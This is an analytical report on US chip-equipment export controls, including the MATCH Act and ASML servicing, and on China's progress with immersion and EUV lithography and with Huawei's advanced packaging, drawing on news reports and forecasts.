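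The committee also wants allied governments to restrict servicing, but it allowed for licences where servicing protects the integrity of a controlled machine, such as some lithography machines. Ending all servicing would also deprive the United States and its allies of information, because visiting engineers can see where a scanner is and may notice what it prints.

### What the MATCH Act would change

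The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would replace much of this patchwork of rules with country-wide bans shared by allies. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced it in April 2026. It would ban the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment in countries the United States considers adversaries, such as China, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). It would also cover older machines than the current Dutch rules do.

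As introduced, the bill gave allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' tools on the basis that the tools contain American technology. ASML would have difficulty avoiding those controls because its scanners contain American parts and its laser subsidiary is in California.

Supporters of the bill want to remove the advantage of buying through a substitute. A ban on selling the NXT:1980i to anyone in China would apply whichever company ordered it and whatever that company promised to print. The bill would also put foreign toolmakers under the same limits as American ones. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican supporter, said the bill would keep the most advanced chipmaking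 equipment out of China.

The Dutch government's main objection to the US MATCH Act is about who decides. Prime Minister Rob Jetten said Europe must be able to determine its own economic future, and he called the act "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing rules. Jetten's government considered the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*), and the Dutch parliament has rallied behind ASML (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act*). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has said that allies should agree on controls together (IO+, 2026, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*). China also objected in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

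ASML could lose considerable sales but could probably absorb the loss. The investment research firm Morningstar put 5 to 7 billion euros of Chinese sales at risk, and a fifth of ASML's 2025 sales of 32.7 billion euros would be about 6.5 billion. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gave a higher figure, up to $9 billion. Morningstar also thought that "ASML could redirect most of that demand somewhere else". ASML's former chief executive Peter Wennink had similarly argued that the world would still need the chips and companies would build the factories in other countries.

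A ban would speed up China's own toolmakers, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said, according to Zhang. But the House Select Committee argued that Beijing already treats chipmaking tools as a top priority and that its toolmakers may be unable to absorb more money. It also argued that partial controls help them more than a wide ban would, because they can replace one banned tool at a time while factories keep running on imported ones, rather than having to replace everything at once.

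Besides money, a toolmaker needs busy factories to use its new scanners and report their faults so that it can improve them. Factories have little reason to put up with those faults while they can buy an NXT:1980i, but a ban would give them one. Dassen is therefore probably right about the longer run. But the committee has the better case for the next few years, when Chinese scanners are unlikely to make up for the ones ASML could no longer sell.

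For AI chips, the servicing ban could matter more than the sales ban because it would affect the scanners SMIC uses now. China already has more scanners than 7 nm production needs, so stopping sales would mainly hold back factories for older chips and memory. The servicing ban would also do the most damage to relations with the Dutch, since ASML would have to stop servicing machines it had sold legally.

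The MATCH Act has come close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In early December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the MATCH Act too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027, but the negotiated text of the defence bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December, includes a version of it.

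That version is softer than the original. Chris McGuire, who served on President Biden's National Security Council, told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today. In lithography, the obvious candidate is the NXT:1980i. McGuire was describing exports, but *ASML besorgt über Verschärfung der US-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an Austrian news report published by trend on 9 December, still described the act as covering maintenance too.

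On 9 December the bill was awaiting final votes, which could come that week, and the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was travelling to Washington to lobby against it. ASML's shares fell more than 3 percent. The company said the effect on its business would depend heavily on coordination between governments and on guidance for carrying out the law.

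## China's own lithography machines

If Chinese factories lost access to ASML's machines and engineers, they would need Chinese-made immersion scanners. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, began making some in 2026 and planned to make about five that year. There is no public evidence that any of them has printed chips for sale. According to the most detailed forecast, Chinese scanners will make 7 nm chips on a large scale between 2032 and 2038, and Chinese EUV machines will reach commercial use between 2037 and 2044.

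### The parts of an immersion scanner

Most of the public evidence about Chinese scanner parts comes from dry machines, which are much easier to build.

The laser has to produce 193 nm light of almost a single wavelength. The lens bends each wavelength slightly differently, so a spread of even a thousandth of a nanometre blurs the image. Beijing Keyi Hongyuan Optoelectronics is China's best-known developer of these lasers. Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS found a surge in Chinese patents on light sources and laser subsystems, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). That makes the laser one of the more promising parts, although patents don't show how long a laser runs before it needs repair.

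The optics are probably harder. An illuminator shapes the laser light, and a projection lens shrinks the mask's pattern to a quarter of its size. An aperture of 1.35 requires very large pieces of glass and curved mirrors, all polished to within about a nanometre of the intended shape. At the end of June 2026, the Shanghai company Xinyihe shipped its first illuminator and projection lens to a leading Chinese scanner maker, according to 中金在线's *芯颐和（米莱芯程子公司）首套iline曝光光学系统顺利发运* (2026). These are for i-line machines, which use 365 nm light and print far coarser features than an immersion scanner. Aishengna's machine must contain an immersion lens, but the lens's maker has not been disclosed.

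The wafer sits on a stage that moves it under the lens while another stage moves the mask in the opposite direction, four times as fast. The two stages must stay synchronized to within a few nanometres. Modern scanners have two wafer stages so they can measure one wafer while exposing another. SMEE, China's oldest scanner maker, has put twin stages of its own design into its latest dry machines. Beijing U-Precision Tech also develops twin stages.

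Building dry machines gives engineers no practice at controlling the water between an immersion scanner's lens and the wafer. The wafer moves quickly under the lens, which can create bubbles that spoil the image or leave droplets that mark the resist. Evaporating water also cools the wafer, which shrinks it slightly and shifts the pattern. Little is public about how well the Chinese machines control these effects.

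Alignment sensors find marks from earlier layers and map the height of the wafer so that the scanner can keep it in focus. SMEE makes its own, but they still need much improvement, judging by a government contract that the company won in December 2025. The contract specifies an overlay of 15 nm, compared with 2.5 nm for ASML's best immersion scanners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The comparison is a little unfair because the contract is for a KrF machine, a dry type that uses 248 nm light and prints less demanding layers. The first KrF tools reached an overlay of only about 100 nm, according to SemiAnalysis, so 15 nm is respectable by historical standards.

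Software coordinates all this and corrects for heat, wear and distortion. ASML has improved its corrections over many years with data from machines in customers' factories. In *Lithography War* (2026), @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous writer who claims 30 years' experience in lithography, considers that data even more valuable than the machines. A Chinese toolmaker with only a handful of scanners in use has very little such data, however good its programmers are.

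A scanner is useless without photoresist, which is supplied separately. Chinese suppliers hold less than 1 percent of the market for the resist that immersion scanners need, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). Most of the rest comes from Japan. Resist usually keeps for only months, so stockpiles would not last as long as spare machines, and a Japanese ban could idle Chinese-made scanners as well as the ASML scanners in China.

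### SMEE and Yuliangsheng

SMEE began in 2002 with a state contract to build a dry 193 nm scanner, but fell well short. According to AI Futures Project, it sold a KrF machine in the early 2010s, earned about $50 million from it and then dropped it for lack of interest. Its dry 193 nm machine, the SSA600, is meant for 90 nm chips. AI Futures Project found no commercial sales since the 2011 prototype, while Tom's Hardware reported that the machine was in mass production by May 2025. Even if Tom's Hardware is right, few factories depend on it. One equipment executive told Nikkei Asia they had seen an SMEE scanner that still did not work properly after a year at a customer's factory.

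Rumours about SMEE's immersion machine, the SSA800, have circulated since 2023. That December a shareholder announced online that the company had developed a 28 nm machine, then quickly deleted the post. No factory is known to use the SSA800.

Yuliangsheng started only in 2022 and moved faster. It is an affiliate of SiCarrier and has had technical help and staff from SMEE. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing a Yuliangsheng immersion scanner and aimed to use such machines in production from 2027. The newspaper likened the scanner to ASML's NXT:1950i, a 2008 machine originally meant for 32 nm-class chips. The test may have been at an early stage. Tom's Hardware thought SMIC was more likely to be printing first patterns than making actual chips.

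### The July 2026 news

On 27 July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported, citing two people familiar with the situation, that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion scanners. The company planned to build about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, and the first machines would go to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. The MATCH Act, as introduced, names all three among the firms it would cut off from ASML.

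Reuters then identified the company as Aishengna, citing one unnamed source. Corporate records show it was founded in August 2023 and has two state-owned shareholders, Shanghai Electric Holding and a subsidiary of Shanghai International Trust. Its registered capital is 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion. It has no website. The source said Aishengna had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and records show it shares an address with Yuliangsheng, according to the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

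Before the merger, in March 2026, SMIC's co-founder Wang Yangyuan and the heads of several large Chinese chip firms had called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for consolidation. Aishengna looks like a response, but it was founded in 2023, so the plan predates their request.

Five machines hardly amount to "mass production." ASML ships about 130 immersion scanners a year and wants to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027. That increase alone would be about 39 machines, nearly twice Aishengna's target for that year. Most of the Chinese machines' parts are domestic, but some critical ones come from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers held back output in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. ASML's shares still fell 8 percent on the first report, which took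 about $44 billion off the company's value.

### Deliveries and tests

Reports disagree about whether the machines have reached customers. On 30 July, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) stated that Aishengna had already delivered its first five. Reuters had reported two days earlier that deliveries were still to come, and in August Tom's Hardware also said the first units were due later in the year. DIGITIMES may have had better sources in the supply chain, or it may have reported five planned deliveries as completed. Neither Aishengna nor any of the three chipmakers seems to have confirmed the deliveries since.

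No test results for speed or overlay were public in August, and none appear to have come out since. In October ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that Chinese lithography makers had not made significant progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). Fouquet has an obvious interest in reassuring investors, but his engineers work in the factories that would receive the Chinese machines.

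His remark about motivation conflicts with Chinese policy. Since the end of 2025, factories adding capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese makers. Lithography accounts for only about a quarter of spending on chipmaking equipment, so a factory could buy every scanner abroad and still meet the quota with Chinese etchers, deposition machines and cleaning tools. The quota therefore doesn't guarantee customers for the new Chinese scanners, although Tom's Hardware says it does.

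### SMEE's claim of 90 percent domestic parts

In November 2026 SMEE showed models of two new scanners at an import fair in Shanghai and said that more than 90 percent of their key components were domestic. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) described them as "front-end systems", machines that print the chip itself rather than its packaging. The term also covers immersion scanners, but SMEE's Chinese statement, carried by 21世纪经济报道, makes clear that both new machines are dry. The SSB800 is an i-line scanner and the SSC800 a KrF scanner, so the claim does not directly concern Aishengna's machine.

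Even for dry scanners, sourcing 90 percent of the parts in China may leave more than 10 percent of the difficulty unsolved. SMEE says it controls the whole supply chain for the lens, the stages and the sensors, which are the hard parts, but it does not list what it still imports. It also says that only its imaging matches that of leading foreign machines of the same type, and that its overlay and speed are still catching up.

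SMEE also says its machines have processed more than 10 million wafers in Chinese factories and are available over 92 percent of the time. Only seven machines could process 10 million wafers in about two years, if each handled 100 wafers an hour for 20 hours a day, 350 days a year. That would still be progress for a company whose scanners had mostly sold for use in chip packaging. It could also help the immersion programme, because stages and sensors partly carry over from one type of scanner to the other.

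### What a factory needs from a scanner

A scanner can print a sharp pattern on a wafer and still not be ready for a factory, which needs it to print thousands of wafers a day with every pattern in the right place. In a note on the July news, JP Morgan analysts listed yield, overlay, speed and "reliability over thousands of wafer runs" as what matters.

ASML's best immersion scanners expose 330 wafers an hour, which is about 7,500 exposures a day at 95 percent uptime. If a new Chinese scanner managed 100 wafers an hour and worked 70 percent of the time, it would make 1,680 exposures a day, and five of them would do only slightly more work than one ASML machine. At that rate, and assuming each wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, the 20 machines planned for 2027 could still handle about 25,000 wafers a month. That is more than 40 percent of the 7 nm-class capacity that SemiAnalysis forecast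 for SMIC in 2026.

The bigger doubt is whether the machines would be accurate enough for 7 nm chips. Overlay, the alignment of one printed layer with another, has to be good both on a single machine and between machines. Every scanner distorts the image slightly differently, so a factory adjusts its scanners until their distortions match. A Chinese scanner that prints a layer on top of one from an ASML machine would have to match the ASML machine's distortions too. SMIC could avoid the problem by first using the Chinese scanners for coarse layers, where errors of a few nanometres do no harm. That would free ASML scanners for the fine layers and so help 7 nm production well before a Chinese machine could print those layers.

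A 28 nm-class scanner can in principle reach 7 nm with multiple patterning, as press accounts of the Aishengna machine usually say. Tom's Hardware is more sceptical about the Yuliangsheng tool and expects chips below 10 nm to require redesigned scanners and several more years. The sceptical view fits the history of ASML's immersion scanners better, because they improved mainly in overlay and speed while their basic optics hardly changed.

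The factory must then qualify the new machine, adjusting it until it is reliable enough for production. Engineers print test wafers, correct the errors, run a few batches of real chips and compare their yield with that of batches from a proven scanner. This typically takes at least a year for new DUV machines, according to a Financial Times report cited by TrendForce. A wafer takes three months or more to become finished chips, so a year allows at most four complete rounds of trial and correction. Machines delivered in the second half of 2026 would therefore be ready for production in the second half of 2027 at the earliest.

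Factories also lose chips during the trials. Supply chain executives told Nikkei Asia that SMIC and CXMT have both kept using domestic equipment despite significant yield losses. Domestic etchers and deposition tools improved through this kind of trial. A bad scanner causes greater losses because it is used on every layer of every wafer.

### A forecast from ASML's history

In June 2026, a month before the Aishengna news, The Substrate and the research group AI Futures Project jointly published a forecast of when China would master both kinds of machine. The first milestone is domestic immersion scanners in large-scale commercial use making 7 nm chips, and the second is domestic EUV machines doing the same at 5 nm or below. A prototype or a few working chips would not count.

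They used two methods, both based on how long the same development took elsewhere. In the first, they compared whole industries, measuring the time from the start of a technology to its commercial use and adding it to the date when China started. In the second, they compared products, finding the old ASML machine most similar to China's best one and adding the years ASML needed from there.

| Method | Yardstick | Years | Added to | Result |
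|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion, industry | first DUV research tool (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm (2018) | 30 | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| Immersion, industry | ASML's first KrF tool (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm (2018) | 27 | SMEE's first KrF tool, 2011 | 2038 |
| Immersion, product | ASML's 2007 machines to the NXT:1980Di (2015) | 8 | Yuliangsheng prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
| Immersion, product | ASML's 2007 machines to TSMC's 7 nm (2018) | 11 | Yuliangsheng prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
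| EUV, industry | EUV research consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm (2020) | 23 | "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| EUV, industry | same | 23 | start of serious Chinese work, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV, product | ASML's 2008 demonstration tool to TSMC's 5 nm (2020) | 12 | Chinese prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
| EUV, product | ASML's 2006 demonstration tool to TSMC's 5 nm (2020) | 14 | Chinese prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

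The forecasters call these results base rates, meaning a starting point to adjust. China could be faster because it knows which approaches worked. For example, ASML tried xenon before settling on tin for its EUV light source, and China can start with tin. China can also hire former ASML staff, steal secrets, take imported machines apart and use AI for design and simulation, and its government is willing to pay. But China could also be slower, because its suppliers are less experienced and its chipmakers have mostly followed others and have been reluctant to use domestic scanners when they could get ASML's.

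The forecast's main weakness, which the forecasters admit, is that it relies almost entirely on ASML's history, and one company's history isn't enough to tell how much of its pace was necessary and how much was luck or circumstance. The forecast also depends heavily on the start date. SMEE's first effort failed, and the state had to launch another in 2008. Counting 30 years from then gives 2038 instead of 2032.

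The 7 nm yardstick probably makes the product method's dates somewhat too late for immersion scanners. ASML took from 2007 to 2015 to get from its early immersion scanners to the NXT:1980Di partly because nobody was ready to make 7 nm chips before then, as the rest of the factory also had to advance one node at a time. Aishengna already has a customer that makes 7 nm chips and can tell it exactly what they require. The argument is much weaker for EUV, which chipmakers wanted for years before ASML could deliver it.

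### What the July news changes

The Aishengna reports do not refute the forecast. Five 28 nm-class machines awaiting tests are far from large-scale 7 nm production, and the forecasters had already considered Yuliangsheng's prototype and its plan for volume production in 2027. The headline of James's article has the first viable 7 nm-capable scanner arriving "by 2038", which is the last year of the forecast range. The middle of the range is about 2035.

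If the reports are right, China has lithography machines beyond the prototype stage. As late as 2025, a supply chain executive told Nikkei Asia that domestic lithography was "a blank spot". The reports also suggest that Yuliangsheng's team is slightly ahead of its schedule. AI Futures Project expected a machine similar to the NXT:1950i in 2027 and dates ASML's original to 2009. If Aishengna's 2026 machine is that good, the product method gives 2032 for matching the NXT:1980Di (six years later) or 2035 for matching TSMC's 7 nm production (nine years later). Both dates are one year earlier than a 2027 machine would give.

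Deliveries in 2027 will be more informative than the announcement was. AI Futures Project regards the use of domestic scanners in working factories as the best sign of progress, and SMIC would provide that sign by taking many of the 20 planned machines.

### Other forecasts

UBS expects China to reach high-volume production with immersion DUV machines between 2028 and 2031, but does not expect it to produce a viable EUV machine within a decade. Based on patents for light sources and lasers, its analysts judged Chinese technology to be as mature as ASML's was in about 2004, roughly 15 years before EUV entered mass production, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*.

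UBS's dates for immersion lithography look much earlier than AI Futures Project's, but UBS's milestone, as reported, doesn't specify 7 nm chips, while AI Futures Project's does. Both forecasts would be right if Chinese scanners were making 28 nm chips in volume by 2030 and 7 nm chips in 2034. Where the forecasts conflict, UBS's evidence is narrower, because patents on lasers reveal little about lenses, stages or water handling.

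JP Morgan's analysts gave no date and noted only that a handful of machines is not volume production. AI Futures Project considers forecasts from the think tank RAND's forecasting initiative and the prediction site Metaculus useful, but very sensitive to how the question is worded and short on detailed reasoning. For example, one Metaculus question is about a "fully functional" Chinese EUV machine. A single prototype might meet that description many years before any factory could use such a machine.

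In March 2026 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis made the bolder prediction that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. The term "pre-commercial" is also vague. ASML's EUV machines were pre-commercial in some sense from 2006 to 2019, so the second half of the prediction could come true without much practical effect.

At the other extreme, @lithos_graphein rules out China building its own versions of the banned immersion scanners by 2030. The writer argues that Nikon builds immersion scanners as good as ASML's and still cannot get them into advanced factories, so a worse Chinese machine has even less chance while ASML's are for sale. The writer therefore thinks the MATCH Act would be a serious mistake, because once ASML's engineers left, Chinese toolmakers would take over maintenance of perhaps 350 machines, with access to all the parts and data in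 them.

This argument is good on incentives but less convincing on secrets. Chinese engineers can already take apart the machines they have, and some factories keep older ASML scanners running with third-party engineers and grey-market parts. It is unclear how much more they would learn from the data that ASML now withholds from its customers. *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) nevertheless reports a similar conclusion from analysts, that Chinese scanners do not endanger ASML's position unless the United States steps in. Any date for a Chinese 7 nm scanner therefore depends partly on what Congress does.

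### The EUV prototype

China's EUV machine is further from production than its immersion scanners. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. The machine fills almost an entire factory floor. It generates EUV light but had not produced a working chip by the time of the report, and no later report says that it has.

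The team built much of the machine from second-hand parts. It took some from older ASML machines and from Nikon and Canon equipment, and bought others from ASML's suppliers on the second-hand market through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them, with bonuses for success. Sources in the project told Reuters that the work would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which reportedly involves more than 3,000 researchers.

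Salvaged parts are good enough for research but not for a production line. ASML forbids its main suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else, and ASML's mirrors come from a Zeiss subsidiary that works only for it. China would have to make the mirrors itself to build even ten machines.

The light source is another obstacle. ASML makes EUV light by hitting tin droplets with a laser. A team under Lin Nan, who worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021, has converted 3.42 percent of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, but commercial use needs about 5.5 percent. A group at Harbin Institute of Technology uses a laser to start the process and an electric discharge for most of the heating. Its source produces about 100 watts, compared with 600 for ASML's, so each exposure would take about six times as long with the same mirrors and resist. The laser should help the electrodes last longer than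 in older discharge sources, where they wear out quickly. But TrendForce reported doubts that the method can match ASML's in power or reliability.

Other routes are further off. Tsinghua University wants to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator 100 to 150 metres around, but the project is still academic. Electron beams can draw very fine patterns without EUV light, but they work point by point, which is too slow for anything except masks, research and prototypes, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*

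The government aims to make chips with the prototype by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) describes the 2028 goal as the start of mass production, which is far more ambitious and very unlikely. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in South Korea, told the newspaper that China could build a one-off demonstration machine but probably not one for high-volume manufacturing within the next decade. China could make its first EUV chip in 2030, which would be a considerable achievement, and still not begin commercial production until 2037 or later.

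## Joining and stacking dies through advanced packaging

Commercial EUV production in China is probably more than a decade away, but Huawei can already put more silicon into one product by joining several dies in a package. This is called advanced packaging when the dies are so close together, and share so many connections, that they work almost as one chip. Most of the steps involve features measured in micrometres (1 µm is 1,000 nm), so the machines are much easier to buy or copy than scanners. Joining small dies side by side helps a factory with many defects more than it helps one with few. Stacking dies shortens the wires between circuits, but every layer still has to be made on a wafer.

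### From solder balls to copper bonds

In a simple package, solder bumps connect the die to the substrate, and larger solder balls connect the substrate to the circuit board. Huawei's Kirin 9030 uses this kind of package, with its working memory in a second package on top. STEEL Team and colleagues found no silicon in it apart from the processor and memory dies. Everything else is organic, made of resin laminates that expand with heat about as much as the circuit board does and so bend it less.

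Organic material is a poor base for dense connections because it expands and contracts with temperature much more than silicon does. If a package cools by 200 °C after soldering and the substrate shrinks by 13 millionths more per degree than the die, the mismatch over 30 mm is about 78 µm. The bumps have to be large and far apart to survive that strain, and the wires on the substrate are coarse too.

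A silicon interposer avoids both problems. It is a thin slice of silicon between the dies and the substrate that carries wiring but usually no transistors. It expands at the same rate as the dies, so they can sit on much smaller solder bumps, called microbumps. Copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias (TSVs) carry power and signals down through the interposer. TSMC's version is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", because TSMC mounts the dies on a wafer of interposers before attaching each interposer to a substrate. A cheaper alternative is a bridge, a small piece of silicon under the facing edges of two dies that provides fine wiring only where the dies need it.

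Hybrid bonding uses no solder. The factory polishes two surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat, with copper pads slightly below the surrounding insulator. When the surfaces are pressed together, the insulators stick. Heat then makes the copper expand until the pads meet and fuse. A speck of dust can hold the surfaces apart over an area far wider than the speck, so hybrid bonding requires a much cleaner room than ordinary packaging.

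| Connection | Typical spacing | Connections per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Solder balls, package to board | 0.4–1 mm | 1–6 |
| Solder bumps, die to substrate | about 130 µm | about 60 |
| Microbumps, die to interposer or bridge | about 40 µm | about 600 |
| Hybrid bonds, Intel | 9 µm | about 12,000 |
| Hybrid bonds, TSMC | 6 µm | about 28,000 |
| Hybrid bonds, Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro | 1.5 µm | about 440,000 |

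The spacings for Intel and TSMC come from gentic news' *Huawei Hits 1.5µm Bond Pitch in Kirin 2026 Chips, Beats TSMC*. The Intel and TSMC processes place dies one at a time, while Huawei appears to bond whole wafers, which makes a fine spacing easier to reach. Makers of camera sensors and the Chinese flash-memory company YMTC have bonded whole wafers for years. Huawei's achievement is to do it with a flagship processor, and the article goes too far in concluding that Huawei had leapfrogged the whole industry.

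### Why two small dies can beat one large one

At 0.5 defects per cm², only 5 percent of 600 mm² dies work. If the same design is split into two 300 mm² dies, 22 percent of those work. Joining the halves without testing them would gain almost nothing, since the chance that both work is 0.22 × 0.22, or about 5 percent. If the factory tests them first, it can discard only the defective halves, so a defect wastes half a chip instead of a whole one.

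The table counts complete products per 300 mm wafer, before any losses in assembly.

| Defects per cm² | One 600 mm² die | Two tested 300 mm² dies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 or 5 | 22 | 4.9 times |
| 0.25 | 20 | 46 | 2.3 times |
| 0.1 | 50 | 73 | 1.5 times |

Splitting the die more than doubles output at about 0.25 defects per cm², the rough working figure for SMIC, but increases it by only about half at TSMC's defect density. Real gains are smaller because spare cores already make many defective large AI dies usable.

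A scanner can print only a limited area in one exposure, which Epoch AI says caps a single die at about 850 mm². Even a factory with excellent yields therefore has to split larger chips into multiple dies. Nvidia's Blackwell exceeds the limit by joining two large dies.

### What the joints cost

Each half needs extra circuits to send signals to the other. If these add 10 percent to the area of a 300 mm² die, the number of pairs per wafer at 0.5 defects per cm² falls from 22 to 17.

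Assembly also destroys some good parts. A package with two compute dies and six memory stacks has eight parts to attach. If each attachment succeeds 98 percent of the time, 85 percent of packages work, so 14 or 15 of the 17 pairs end up in working packages. That is still three times as many as with the single large die. But when a package fails, its memory is lost too, and memory is one of the most expensive parts of an accelerator.

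Links between dies use more power than wires within one. As a rough guide, moving one bit takes about half a picojoule across an interposer and three times as much across an organic substrate. Nvidia rates the link between Blackwell's two dies at 10 terabytes (TB) per second, or 80 trillion bits. At that speed, the link would use about 40 watts on an interposer and 120 watts on a substrate. A designer who doesn't have that much power available has to make the link slower.

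### How Huawei assembles its Ascend chips

Huawei has built its Ascend accelerators from several dies from the start. The original Ascend 910 combined a compute die, an input/output die and four memory stacks, plus two blank pieces of silicon to even out the layout, according to Tom's Hardware.

Huawei joined the two compute dies of the Ascend 910C more loosely than Nvidia joined Blackwell's. Each die has its own silicon interposer, and an organic substrate connects the two interposers, according to the analyst Lennart Heim, as reported by TrendForce. A signal between the dies therefore has to go down through one interposer, across the substrate and up through the other.

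BestHub's *Inside Huawei’s Ascend 910C AI Chip* relays an estimate that the link between the 910C's two halves carries a tenth to a twentieth as much data as those in Nvidia's packages. It gives no measurement, so the figure is only a rough guide. Nvidia's Blackwell link carries 10 TB per second, so the estimate would put the 910C's at 0.5 to 1 TB per second. Each half reads its own memory at about 1.6 TB per second, so a program that kept fetching data from the other half would run those transfers at about a third to two thirds of the normal speed. The 910C therefore probably works best when software treats it as two chips.

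The 910C uses two medium-sized interposers, which are easier to make than one large one, and a fault in either ruins less silicon. But joining the two dies proved difficult and added to shortages of the chip, according to a news report copied on the forum SemiWiki.

Less is public about the Ascend 950. Epoch AI describes two compute dies, but in an earlier investor newsletter, *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*, Convequity thought the 950PR had a single compute die. Epoch AI's account fits the yield arithmetic better, though no published teardown confirms either. Huawei packages the same compute silicon with its own HiBL 1.0 memory in the 950PR and its own HiZQ 2.0 memory in the 950DT. The 950PR is meant for recommendation systems and for the stage when a model reads its prompt.

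Huawei did not disclose how it would package the chip or the memory when it announced the 950, Tom's Hardware noted. In *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026), He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's chip business, later named the methods for the whole Ascend line until about 2030: chiplets (small dies designed to work together), side-by-side packaging, and stacking with microbumps or hybrid bonds of standard pitch. She called these techniques mature.

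TrendForce reported that a Huawei patent shows an Ascend chip with several compute dies and what look like bridges between them, similar to designs from TSMC and Intel. Companies patent many designs they never sell, so the patent is weak evidence about future products.

### Chinese packaging firms and their tools

US sanctions bar Huawei from TSMC's CoWoS lines, so it needs Chinese firms for advanced packaging. SJ Semiconductor offers the closest Chinese counterpart to CoWoS, mounting dies on silicon interposers. It began in 2014 as a joint venture between SMIC and JCET, and the United States put it on the Entity List together with SMIC in December 2020. JCET is the world's third-largest contract packaging company, and Tongfu Microelectronics is the main packager for the American chip designer AMD. Both offer chiplet packaging, as does their smaller rival Huatian. The three firms' experience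 with ordinary packages is a strength, but they have much less experience with large interposers.

Reliable figures for Chinese interposer capacity are scarce, but Huawei's needs can be estimated. If the interposer for an Ascend 950PR measures 40 mm by 40 mm, enough for two 400 mm² dies and their memory, about 27 would fit on a wafer. The 750,000 chips that Huawei reportedly planned for 2026 would then need about 28,000 interposer wafers, or 2,300 a month. If a fifth of the packages failed, they would need perhaps 2,900 a month. TSMC's CoWoS lines handle tens of thousands of wafers a month, so China could have far less capacity than TSMC and still have enough for Huawei's current plans.

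Interposers are not especially hard for SMIC to make, because their wires are far coarser than those on a 7 nm chip. Interposer size is a better measure of how far behind China is. TSMC mounts both of Blackwell's dies and eight memory stacks in one continuous assembly, while Huawei split the 910C's dies and memory stacks between two interposers.

The leading packages are still growing. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) describes designs so large that cutting their rectangular interposers from round wafers wastes much of each wafer. Some packages now give off several kilowatts of heat, too much for conventional cooling. Chinese firms will face the same problems if they build similar packages.

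The United States, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control hybrid bonding equipment that places single dies on a wafer, according to B.W. Yang of National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, in TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*. Yang said Huawei can more easily get machines that bond two whole wafers, such as those of the Austrian company EVG. Yang added that two Chinese toolmakers, Naura and Piotech, can supply bonding tools for a pitch of 1.5 µm.

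### Where Chinese lithography machines already sell

Packaging also needs lithography, to make bumps and the wires that spread signals out from a die. Most of the machines SMEE has sold are for packaging, and in November 2026 it showed new packaging models beside its dry scanners, DIGITIMES reported.

The optics are much easier. With 365 nm light, an aperture of 0.2 and a k₁ of 0.6, the Rayleigh criterion gives:

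0.6 × 365 nm / 0.2 ≈ 1,100 nm, or 1.1 µm

That is fine enough for most packaging wires. The small aperture also keeps the image sharp over a depth of several micrometres, which helps with bent wafers and thick resist. Overlay errors of a few hundred nanometres are usually harmless, whereas ASML's best immersion scanners need to stay within 2.5 nm.

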